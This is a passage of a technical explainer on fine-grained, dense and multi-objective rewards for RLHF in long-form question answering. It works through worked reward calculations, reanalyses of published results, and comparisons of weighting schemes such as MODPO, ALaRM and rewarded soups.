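- $L_k$ is the number of segments that model $k$ scores: every sub-sentence for relevance, every sentence for factuality, and one segment, the whole answer, for completeness.
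- $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)$ equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else.
- $R_{\phi_k}(x,y,j)$ is the score of segment $j$ in answer $y$ to prompt $x$. It is +1 or −1 for relevance and factuality, and can be any number for completeness.
- $w_k$ is the weight that the developer gives to model $k$.
- $P_\theta$ is the policy, $P_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}$ is the model it started as, $a_t$ is the token, and $s_t$ is all the text before it. The last term is the KL penalty, with strength $\beta$.

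Most tokens don't end a segment, so their only reward is the KL penalty, which can be sizeable. Wu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3 for these runs, so a token that is twice as likely as it was under the starting model receives a penalty of 0.21 ($0.3 \times \ln 2$).

### A worked example

Suppose the policy answers the question about who ruled France in 1830 like this:

Charles X ruled France until 1830, having been born at Versailles. A revolution then forced him out, and his son Louis-Philippe took the throne.

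The commas divide the two sentences into four sub-sentences. The one about Versailles is irrelevant, and the second sentence is false because Louis-Philippe was a distant cousin of Charles X. Assume that the relevance and factuality models get all of this right, that the completeness score is 1 because both kings appear, and that the weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Without the KL penalty, the rewards are:

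| Last token of | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward inside the answer | Same total, paid at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "until 1830" | +0.3 | – | – | +0.3 | 0 |
| "at Versailles" | −0.3 | +0.5 | – | +0.2 | 0 |
| "forced him out" | +0.3 | – | – | +0.3 | 0 |
| "took the throne" | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

None of these rewards is negative, although the answer contains a digression and a falsehood. Their effect on training depends on how they compare with the rewards for other text the policy could have written. Without the remark about Versailles, the first sentence would get 0.8 instead of 0.5. Calling Louis-Philippe a cousin would raise the last reward from 0.1 to 1.1.

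The scoring also favors putting a true digression in a sentence of its own. Attached to another sentence with a comma, the digression lowers the total reward by 0.3, but as a short separate sentence it raises it by 0.2, because the reward for being true outweighs the penalty for being irrelevant. The scores are added over the answer rather than averaged, so each further sentence that is true and relevant also raises the total, and a policy could exploit this by writing longer answers. In the experiment, the trained model's answers to the development questions were only about 5% longer than the starting model's.

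### How a score reaches earlier tokens

PPO turns these rewards into an advantage for each token, which Wu and colleagues compute as

$$A_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\,\big(r_{t'}+\gamma V_\psi(s_{t'+1})-V_\psi(s_{t'})\big)$$

where $V_\psi$ is the value model's prediction of the rewards still to come. The bracket measures the surprise at position $t'$, which is the reward there plus any change in the expected future reward. The token at $t$ gets credit or blame for its own surprise and for all later ones, and the factor $(\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}$ shrinks those that are further away.

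Wu and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ separately for each method and chose 0.95 for fine-grained rewards and 0.99 for preference rewards. If $\gamma$ is 1, a surprise 5 tokens later counts for 77% of its full weight under fine-grained rewards and 95% under preference rewards. At 20 tokens the figures are 36% and 82%, and at 100 tokens they are 0.6% and 37%.

In the example, the penalty for the false sentence comes at "throne", a few tokens after "son". Most of it reaches "son", and much less reaches the correct statement about Charles X. With a $\lambda$ of 0.99, a single final score would give the correct statement and the false one nearly the same credit.

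The value model can improve on this. Once it has learned that "his son Louis-Philippe" tends to precede a penalty, its prediction falls as soon as the policy writes "son", and that fall counts against the word. A good enough value model could do the same with a single final score, so rewards inside the answer aren't strictly necessary. They make the prediction easier because they show which sentence each penalty applies to.

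The low $\lambda$ is a disadvantage for completeness, which is scored only at the end of the answer. In a 100-token answer, almost none of that score reaches the opening words directly, so training the policy to write openings that lead to complete answers depends on the value model's predictions.

### Results from 2023

Training T5-large with the fine-grained rewards took about 15 hours on two GPUs. Wu and colleagues compared the resulting model with the starting model, a model trained by reinforcement learning on overall preferences, and a fully supervised model trained on human-written answers to all the training questions.

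| Model | Sub-sentences with no predicted relevance error | Sentences with no predicted factual error | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Fully supervised | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference-trained | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-grained | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The first three scores come from the same reward models that trained the fine-grained model, so they favour it. As an independent check, the workers who had supplied the feedback marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. They found the lowest rate of factual errors in the fine-grained model's answers. The preference-trained model also made far fewer factual errors than the starting model, but it produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. The fine-grained model produced less of such text than either, although Wu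 and colleagues say reinforcement learning improved this aspect little or not at all.

The workers also compared pairs of answers for completeness and, when one answer came from the preference-trained model, for overall quality. Wu and colleagues don't give significance tests for these comparisons. The last column below shows the results of a two-sided sign test, calculated for this report from their percentages. The test ignores ties and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the remaining questions at least as unevenly.

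| Fine-grained model against | Judged on | Wins | Ties | Losses | Sign test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Completeness | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% | 0.01 |
| Fully supervised | Completeness | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% | 0.31 |
| Preference-trained | Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% | 0.01 |
| Preference-trained | Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% | 0.29 |

The gain in completeness over preference training, 39 wins to 19 losses, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the overall gain, 61 wins to 49 losses, could easily be. A 95% confidence interval for the overall difference between wins and losses runs from about −4 to +16 percentage points. If the true difference were the 6 points found in the workers' judgments, a study would need about 1,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, more than the 948 in the entire test set. The reported advantage in completeness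 over the fully supervised model isn't established either.

The experiment is good evidence that training on separate error types reduced at least one of them, but much weaker evidence that people preferred the result. The preference-trained model was also a fairly weak baseline, since its reward model predicted only 57% of the workers' choices.

We also can't tell from the experiment whether the gain came from denser rewards or from scoring aspects separately. The two training methods differed in both, and also in the type of labels, reward model accuracy and PPO settings. A cleaner test would use the same three reward models twice, once with each score at its own position and once with the sum at the last token, as in the final column of the example. Wu and colleagues don't report such a run.

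### Density on its own: toxic language

Their side experiment on toxic language comes much closer to isolating the effect of reward density. The policy, GPT-2 large, continued prompts from the web that often lead to offensive text. Perspective, a toxicity detector, scored the text from 0 to 1. In one run, the policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In another, it received a reward after each sentence, based on the change in toxicity.

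Apart from a constant, both runs gave a finished text the same total reward, so the main difference was when the reward arrived.

Wu and colleagues measured toxicity by taking the highest toxicity score among four continuations of each prompt and averaging over prompts. They also reported perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text and is lower for fluent writing.

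| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. These rewards required calling Perspective once per sentence instead of once per text.

The PPO run with sentence rewards had a weaker KL penalty (a $\beta$ of 0.1 instead of 0.3) and a lower $\lambda$, because Wu and colleagues chose settings that brought the two runs to a similar perplexity. They had found that a weaker penalty lowers toxicity and raises perplexity, so the weaker penalty probably accounts for part of the drop in toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081, but it doesn't explain why perplexity was also lower.

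Perspective supplied both the rewards and the final measurement, so the result mainly shows that dense rewards helped the policy score better on Perspective. The texts also had at most 48 tokens, half the length of a typical answer in the question-answering experiment. The benefit of dense rewards could well be larger with longer texts, since a single final score would have to cover more tokens.

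### Dense rewards from whole-answer preferences

The toxicity experiment needed no sentence labels, because Perspective can score any piece of text. An ordinary preference reward model can supply dense rewards too.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward model's score among the tokens of the answer. When the reward model computes a score, it gives each token an attention weight, a positive number that determines how much the token contributes to the next step of the calculation. The method takes the weights from the model's last layer and scales them so that the answer's tokens have shares that add up to 1. If an answer scores 2 and a token's share is 0.1, the token gets a reward of 0.2. This requires almost no extra computation.

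Because the shares add up to 1, every finished answer keeps its original total reward, and the best possible policy stays the same. This doesn't determine which policy training will reach. The experiments tested this, with equal shares for all tokens as another comparison. The table gives the average reward during training, so both faster learning and a higher final reward raise a method's score.

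| Task and policy | Attention shares | Equal shares | One final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-J | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Single replies in a chat, OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

For summaries, the three methods performed about equally well. In the chat task, splitting the reward equally across the reply achieved 86% of the gain, although equal shares carry no information about which parts are good. Most of that gain must therefore come from easier optimisation rather than from rewarding the right parts. For film reviews, however, equal shares did worse than a single final reward.

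Chan and colleagues limited the film reviews to four length ranges between 20 and 160 tokens. As the reviews got longer, training with one final reward became unstable and more of its runs failed, while the dense methods stayed stable. The final-reward runs that didn't fail ended up about as good as those on short reviews. Chan and colleagues did not search extensively for better settings, and a wider search might have prevented some of the failures.

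Attention shares are weak at targeting factual errors because they are all positive, so every token gets a reward with the same sign as the whole score. If the answer about France scores well overall, the words "his son" also get a positive reward.

*RED* (2024) avoids this by scoring the answer after every token and using the change in score as that token's reward. A false word can then receive a negative reward even in a good answer, and the method uses an existing reward model without retraining it. However, it depends on scores for unfinished answers, which such a model was not trained to score.

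Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, trained a reward model for parts of answers, but still only on preferences between whole answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the answer into segments. A new one starts wherever the language model was very uncertain about the next token, since the rest of a phrase is usually easier to predict than its beginning.
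2. Train the reward model to score each segment so that the average over an answer predicts which answer people preferred.
3. During PPO, divide each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

They compared this with other units, training a new reward model for each. The policy was Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. A version of GPT-4 judged answers to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a fixed reference model, with and without a correction for length.

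| Unit that receives a reward | Win rate corrected for length | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 |

Finer units did not reliably help. Sentence rewards raised the raw win rate, but they also produced the longest answers, and the advantage disappeared after the correction for length. Yin and colleagues also end sentences at commas and colons, so their sentences are closer to the sub-sentences of the fine-grained experiment. On Phi-3-mini, token and whole-answer rewards differed by less than a percentage point after the length correction, but on two other starting models token rewards did better by about 3 points each. Segment rewards came first on all three models.

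Two further runs help to explain the result. When the segment reward model gave only one score at the end, the corrected win rate was 27.2%, almost the same as for an ordinary preference model. Placing the rewards inside the answer raised it to 31.1%. This is fairly direct evidence that denser rewards help, although the two setups also combined the scores differently, averaging them over segments for the final score but summing them for the dense rewards. A model that has learned to score whole answers can score their parts poorly. When the ordinary preference model had to score segments, the win rate fell to 14.4%, and answers shrank to less than half the untrained model's length.

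Scaling the rewards mattered even more than the choice of unit. Reward models tend to give different scores at the beginning and end of an answer, so Yin and colleagues corrected each segment's reward for its position. Without this correction, their method's win rate fell to between 17% and 20%, well below the win rate with a single final reward. A developer who tries dense rewards once and finds no gain may have scaled them badly.

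These experiments show that a developer can often get the optimisation benefit of dense rewards from ordinary preferences, but none of them measured whether the answers were true. Dividing a score differently can't supply information about facts that was missing from the preferences.

### Do step labels teach more than outcome labels?

Researchers on mathematical reasoning have studied the value of denser labels most directly. In their terms, "process supervision" means labeling each step of a solution, and "outcome supervision" means labeling the result. Wu and colleagues compare their dense rewards to OpenAI's step-by-step process reward.

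*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared training reward models on labels for each step with training them on labels for whole solutions. A large reward model stood in for human labellers and judged solutions from a smaller model, with between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. Each newly trained reward model was then tested on picking the best of 500 solutions. At every amount of data, the models trained on step labels did significantly better than both those trained on the large model's verdicts on whole solutions and those trained on whether the final answer was correct.

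This experiment tested the selection of finished solutions, not reinforcement learning. Step labels may also help more in mathematics than in explanations, because one wrong step usually invalidates the rest of a proof. In an explanation, a sentence about Charles X can still be correct even if a remark about Louis-Philippe is false.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that step labels should not have a large advantage in principle. They consider a fixed dataset of attempts at a task, each with $H$ steps and a label for the total reward only. A learner can still estimate a reward for every step by choosing the reward function whose sums best match the totals. Their main theorem bounds the resulting error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

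$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D_O|}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true expected reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the learned step rewards. $|\mathcal D_O|$ is the number of labelled attempts, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all steps and situations, between how often the new policy takes a step in a situation and how often the policy that produced the data did so. If the new policy does so 10% of the time and the old one did so 1% of the time, the ratio for that step and situation is 10.

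The result is surprising because a learned reward function could overrate one step, underrate another by the same amount, and still predict the total perfectly. The proof relies on many different paths leading through the same situation. If the errors before that situation varied from path to path, the errors after it could not cancel all of them, so the predicted totals would be wrong for some attempts.

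Jia and colleagues extend the theorem to preferences between attempts, and conclude that any gap between the two kinds of supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Several of their assumptions fit long answers badly:

- **Different paths have to meet.** When a language model writes token by token, its situation at any point is the entire text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same place. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in their discussion of DPO, that covering single steps then amounts to covering whole texts. The probabilities of whole texts can differ enormously between two policies, which makes the guarantee weak for step labels as well as outcome labels.
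- **The total has to be the sum of the step rewards.** An overall preference may not be. WebGPT contractors were supposed to put unsupported information first, yet their verdicts hardly reflected it. Such labels don't contain the sum that the learner needs to take apart.
- **Extra factors of $H$ have to be tolerable.** For a given error, the bound on the number of labelled attempts grows with the cube of the number of steps. Going from 4 steps to 40 multiplies it by 1,000, although the bound may be loose.

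The theorem also covers only data collected in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy keeps producing new answers. For that setting, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that outcome feedback is enough for efficient learning if one set of data could cover all the policies under consideration reasonably well and the learner's models can represent the true rewards and values. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which learning from outcome feedback takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step feedback as the number of features that determine the reward grows.

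They also found that the usual order of training in RLHF, fitting a reward model first and then exploring based on its scores, can fail completely in the worst case, because the learner may never try the actions that would correct the reward model's mistakes. This is a reason to collect new labels on the policy's own answers during training, but the failure comes from a constructed example and does not show that RLHF will fail.

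Neither paper establishes whether annotators should label individual sentences. The theory concerns how much can be recovered from a total score that accurately reflects its parts. When the overall label doesn't reflect factual accuracy, separate labels for accuracy would help even if each one covered a whole answer.

### Credit for a single claim

Even a sentence can be too large a unit for factual feedback. "A revolution then forced him out, and his son Louis-Philippe took the throne" contains several true claims and one false one, yet the factuality penalty applies to the whole sentence. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each claim separately. It uses GRPO, which normally gives every token in a response the same advantage.

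The method scores the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. GPT-4o splits each sentence of the reasoning into claims and identifies the tokens that express each one. A smaller model compares each claim with supplied Wikipedia extracts and gives it a score $r$ from −1 (contradicted) to +1 (supported).

Because this verifier makes mistakes, Xie and colleagues also estimate how far to trust each score. They remove the sentence of evidence most similar to the claim and run the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't depend on the evidence, and it gets a low reliability weight $w$. The new advantage for the claim's tokens is

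$$\bar A = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

where $A$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole response. Suppose a response is better than the others in its group, with an advantage of 0.8, but contains a false claim with a score of −0.9. If the reliability weight is 0.7, the claim's tokens get an advantage of −0.26, so training discourages them while it encourages the rest. With a weight of 0.2 they get +0.50, and the doubtful verdict only softens the encouragement. In the experiments, this adjustment reversed the direction of training for about 11% of the claims.

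Xie and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models and tested them on four benchmarks for false statements. These are averages for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training | Where the factual signal goes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No factual signal | 23.2 |
| KnowRL | Whole response | 22.7 |
| FSPO | Reasoning step | 20.0 |
| FaithRL | Reasoning step | 23.6 |
| FARCA, averaged over each sentence | Sentence | 24.4 |
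| FARCA | Claim | 25.4 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because their training differed only in where the credit went. Claim-level credit scored about one point higher than sentence-level credit. Treating every verdict as fully reliable lowered the score by about as much, to 24.4. KnowRL and FSPO scored below GRPO, which used no factual signal, so adding finer-grained factual checks did not guarantee improvement.

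The size of these gains is uncertain because the table gives single scores without error ranges. FARCA also improved mathematics even more than factuality, scoring 63.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark against 53.2% for GRPO on the same data, although it used ordinary GRPO to train on the mathematics problems. Better factual credit doesn't obviously explain that improvement, so some of FARCA's advantage over the other methods may have another cause.

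FARCA has not been tested on long-form question answering. Its benchmarks require short answers, numerical results or the recognition of a false statement, and the method checks the reasoning rather than the text a reader would see. The formula could be applied to long answers, where sentences often mix true and false claims. But the training questions came with Wikipedia extracts chosen to support their answers. An open "why" question would need evidence for every claim the policy might make, and where evidence is missing, the verifier could treat a true claim like a false one.

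## Setting the balance between relevance, factuality and completeness

A developer who rewards relevance, factuality and completeness separately must also decide how much each should count. Wu and colleagues set this balance with the weights $w_k$ in their reward formula. Small changes to one of these weights noticeably altered the length and content of the answers.

### Three settings of one weight

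Wu and colleagues kept the factuality weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3, then trained the policy with relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. They named the resulting models "short", "medium" and "long". The medium model is the fine-grained model from their main results.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (short) | 75 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 49.0 |
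| 0.3 (medium) | 99 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.9 |
| 0.2 (long) | 110 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.7 |

Relevance and factuality are again measured as the share of text with no predicted error, while completeness has no fixed scale. The paper doesn't specify the unit of length, but it is probably tokens.

The reward models used to train the policies also produced these scores, but the researchers read 30 examples and found the same pattern in 24. ROUGE hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only that score would miss most of the difference between the models.

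One test question was when the French joined the American Revolution on the colonists' side. The short model's 65-word answer mentions secret French supplies from 1775, a treaty in 1778, and later help from Spain and the Dutch Republic. The medium model's answer, at 106 words, adds a sentence about Britain declaring war on France on 17 March 1778. The long model's answer, at 121 words, also names the two treaties that France had signed. All three answers are copied almost entirely from the passages.

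The short model omits the declaration of war, arguably the best answer to the question, but keeps the sentence about Spain and the Dutch Republic. A higher relevance weight makes the policy follow the relevance model more closely, including its mistakes.

### Why less weight on relevance brings more facts

Lowering the relevance weight raised factuality. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance reward discourages the model from drawing on the passages, which makes its answers shorter, less complete and less factual. They don't calculate the effect, but it is easy to estimate from their reward formula.

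Suppose the policy could add one more sentence with $m$ sub-sentences. Let $q$ be the chance that the factuality model accepts the sentence, and $p$ the chance that the relevance model accepts each sub-sentence. Each acceptance earns +1 and each rejection −1, before weighting. With a relevance weight of $w_1$ and a factuality weight of $w_2$, the sentence earns on average

$$w_2(2q-1) + w_1\,m\,(2p-1)$$

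Consider a copied sentence that has little to do with the question. The factuality model will almost certainly accept it, but the relevance model probably won't. With $q = 0.95$, $p = 0.2$, two sub-sentences and a factuality weight of 0.5, the result depends on the relevance weight:

| Relevance weight | From factuality | From relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.45 | −0.24 | +0.21 |
| 0.3 | +0.45 | −0.36 | +0.09 |
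| 0.4 | +0.45 | −0.48 | −0.03 |

Adding the sentence raises the total reward at relevance weights of 0.2 and 0.3 but not at 0.4. At 0.2, it would do so even if the relevance model were certain to reject both sub-sentences.

This works only for sentences that the factuality model is likely to accept. If a digression in the policy's own words had a 60% chance of acceptance, the factuality reward would contribute only 0.10 and the total would be negative at all three settings. A lower relevance weight therefore mainly adds copied text, which raises the share of the answer that the passages support and often contains information that the completeness model rewards.

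The calculation leaves out the completeness reward, which would often make the extra sentence more attractive, as well as the KL penalty and PPO's discounting of later rewards. The values of $p$ and $q$ are made up, so the exact tipping point of 0.375 means little, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them as long as $p$ is below one half.

Punctuation also affects the balance, because the researchers split sentences into sub-sentences at commas. If the comma inside the date counts, the sentence about Britain's declaration of war has five sub-sentences, so its relevance affects the reward five times and its factuality only once.

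### Removing one reward at a time

Wu and colleagues also trained the policy leaving out one reward at a time. These results come from the development questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the previous scores.

| Rewards used | Average length | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 97 | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.1 |
| All three | 102 | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.3 |
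| No relevance | 179 | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.5 |
| No factuality | 78 | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.2 |
| No completeness | 94 | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.6 |

One question was how much it cost to raise the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that ran aground off Italy in 2012. Without the relevance reward, the model copied a long account of the salvage and gave the cost of the disaster twice. Without the factuality reward, it answered in one sentence that raising the ship had cost about $2 billion, but in the passages that figure covers the whole disaster, including compensation for the victims and scrapping the ship. Without the completeness reward, the answer was short and left out the accident. It also gave the ship its sister ship's delivery date, a factual error that the two remaining rewards didn't prevent.

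Removing the relevance reward lowered the share of sentences judged factual from 0.825 to 0.771, although reducing its weight had raised that share. The total factuality reward probably still rose, because the rewards add up over the answer. If sentences stayed about the same length, the total rose by nearly half.

Removing the completeness reward changed length the least. Completeness and relevance both had a weight of 0.3, but their influence differed. The average completeness score rose by 0.47 from the short model to the long one, which adds 0.14 to the weighted reward, while changing a single sub-sentence from irrelevant to relevant adds 0.6.

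The rewards also traded off against each other during training. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then rose. Factuality rose throughout.

Factuality and completeness could rise together because the policy could satisfy both by copying the passages it was given. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) dropped completeness from one experiment on the same data for this reason.

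A model that answers from memory can't do this. Each additional sentence may cover a missing point, but it may also be false. If it has less than a 50% chance of passing the factual check, adding it lowers the expected factuality reward, even though the completeness reward favours continuing. The three settings are therefore a poor guide to what would happen on open questions without passages.

### Training several balances with preferences

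Trying another set of reward weights normally requires another reinforcement learning run. Zhou and colleagues proposed multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which extends DPO to several rewards and needs less computation. It uses preferences for one objective and existing reward models for the others.

With one preference dataset and one additional aspect, the loss for a pair of answers is

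$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\beta\,\Delta_\pi-(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_r\Big]\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the preferences and $1-\alpha$ the weight on the aspect. $\Delta_r$ is the aspect score of the preferred answer minus that of the other. $\Delta_\pi$ measures how much more the policy has come to favour the preferred answer than the reference model does:

$$\Delta_\pi=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

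If $\alpha$ is 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. Otherwise, the second term adjusts how strongly each preference label affects the policy. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and training has just begun, so $\Delta_\pi$ is zero. If the preferred answer is also 2 points more relevant than the rejected one, the label moves the policy toward it about seven times as strongly as if it were 2 points less relevant. In theory, this loss has the same optimal policy as a weighted sum of the two rewards.

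Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on QA-Feedback with LLaMA-7B. They paired overall preferences with relevance, factuality or completeness. For each pair, they trained models with preference weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 to estimate the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved on one aspect without getting worse on the other. MODPO gave better fronts than reinforcement learning for all three pairs, at similar distances from the reference model. The researchers think the +1 and −1 rewards for relevance and factuality made reinforcement learning noisier, which would explain why MODPO's advantage was smaller for completeness, which has a continuous score.

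Training one model took 9.4 GPU hours instead of 34.0. Three objectives with weights in steps of one third give ten combinations, so training a model for each would take about 94 hours instead of 340.

However, the comparison relied on the reward models used in training, without human evaluation. Models with a low preference weight sometimes copied passages to avoid factual errors and omissions. MODPO also scores each aspect only once per answer, so it keeps the aspects separate but doesn't reward individual parts of an answer.

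Another difficulty is that two aspects can favour different answers in the same pair. One answer about the atmosphere may contain no errors but omit argon, while the other includes argon and a false claim. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) found that such conflicts worsen the Pareto fronts that DPO-based methods reach. The paper proposes having the model generate answers that resolve the conflict, such as one that includes argon without the false claim, and training on those.

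### Overall quality first, factuality second

In *ALaRM*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a factuality reward only when an answer was already good overall. They measured overall quality with UltraRM-13B, an existing preference reward model. They reused Wu and colleagues' QA-Feedback questions, starting model and aspect reward models.

An answer below a quality threshold receives only the UltraRM score. An answer above it also receives a factuality reward, which the method converts to a positive number so that crossing the threshold always increases the total reward. About 30% of the starting model's sampled answers scored above the threshold.

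Lai and colleagues measured how often each candidate reward ranked pairs of answers differently from UltraRM. Factuality differed least often, so they kept it and dropped relevance, completeness and length. This makes training more consistent, but it also discards the rewards most likely to contain information that UltraRM's overall score lacks. For example, if overall preferences give completeness too little weight, a completeness reward would fail this test because it ranks answers differently.

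The last column of the table shows how often GPT-3.5 preferred ALaRM's answers to those of each alternative, ignoring ties. The ranges show the variation across three training runs.

| Reward used in training | UltraRM score | Factuality | Length in tokens | Win rate of ALaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality only | 0.608 | 0.736 | 88 | 59.1% ± 1.9 |
| Factuality only | 0.538 | 0.752 | 117 | 49.2% ± 4.0 |
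| Sum of both | 0.598 | 0.738 | 99 | 54.0% ± 5.9 |
| ALaRM | 0.617 | 0.752 | 98 | – |

ALaRM had the best UltraRM score and tied for the best factuality score. But in comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, it clearly beat only the model trained on overall quality. Its lead over the model trained on a simple sum of the rewards was smaller than the variation between runs, and it did no better than the model trained on factuality alone. That model also produced the longest answers, as the extra-sentence calculation would predict when no relevance reward limits length.

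### Choosing the balance after training

The weights in all these methods have to be chosen before training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed choosing the balance afterwards. They train a separate copy of the same starting model on each reward, then average the numbers inside the networks, which are also called weights. For two trained networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the combined network is

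$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1+\lambda\,\theta_2$$

As $\lambda$ increases from 0 to 1, the averaged network's behaviour shifts gradually from one network's to the other's, without any more training. Averaging can work here because both copies start from the same pretrained model and stay fairly close to it, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce nonsense.

In the experiment closest to the balance between factuality and completeness, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to summarise text using two reward models, one focused on completeness and the other on factuality. They compared the averaged networks with networks trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards, measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for direct training. Averaging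 therefore came close to direct training while needing only two training runs.

They also tested answers to Stack Exchange questions, but both reward models judged whether the answer was adequate overall, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging can balance separate aspects of a long answer. Zhou and colleagues tried a DPO version of the method on a different trade-off, between helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that MODPO consistently did better.

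Long-form question answering could be a harder case because training on one aspect alone can produce extreme behaviour. A model trained only for relevance might give one-line answers, and one trained only for completeness might copy whole passages. Averaging the two models may produce sensible medium-length answers, but none of these experiments tested this. It might be safer to start from two models that were each trained with some reward for every aspect, such as the short and long models of Wu and colleagues.

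### What a weighted sum can miss

A weighted sum can fail to find some good compromises, however carefully a developer searches for weights. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that it can reach only the convex part of a Pareto front, the part that bulges outward. A small example with three possible policies shows the problem:

| Policy | Relevance | Completeness |
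|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Exhaustive | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Neither of the other policies beats the balanced one on both aspects, but no choice of weights selects the balanced policy. If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always scores 0.45, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.50.

Tchebycheff scalarization instead looks at the aspect that falls furthest short of an ideal value. It minimises

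$$\max_k\; w_k\,(z_k^*-r_k)$$

where $r_k$ is the score on aspect $k$ and $z_k^*$ the ideal score. With equal weights and an ideal of 1, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.50 for the brief and exhaustive policies and 0.275 for the balanced one, which therefore wins.

This method is harder to use with neural networks because the maximum switches abruptly from one aspect to another, which slows training, and because the ideal scores are usually unknown. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a resource-allocation benchmark, estimated the ideal scores during training. When the fronts were strongly non-convex, it got its most robust results with a smoothed version of the formula.

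A language model could switch at random between the brief and exhaustive behaviours and average 0.50 on both aspects. These averages are higher than the balanced policy's, but every reader would get an answer that fails completely on one aspect. Because averages can hide a lack of balance within individual answers, a developer should also check the scores of single answers.

It is unclear how often this problem affects real training. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses Tchebycheff scalarization to improve the software around AI agents, points out that the method's advantage matters only when the objectives conflict. In one of its experiments, a single design was best on both objectives. In Wu and colleagues' answers, relevance and completeness conflicted, but factuality and completeness mostly rose together. Results from three models trained with weighted sums can't show what other compromises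 were possible.

A developer can also set a minimum for one reward and maximise another, as *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) does. In a synthetic example with a known Pareto front, this kind of constraint came close to the front, while existing methods missed it. A minimum is also easier to explain than a weight. A reader learns more from "as complete as possible, with no more than one unsupported sentence in twenty" than from "0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness".

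### Several rewards in GRPO

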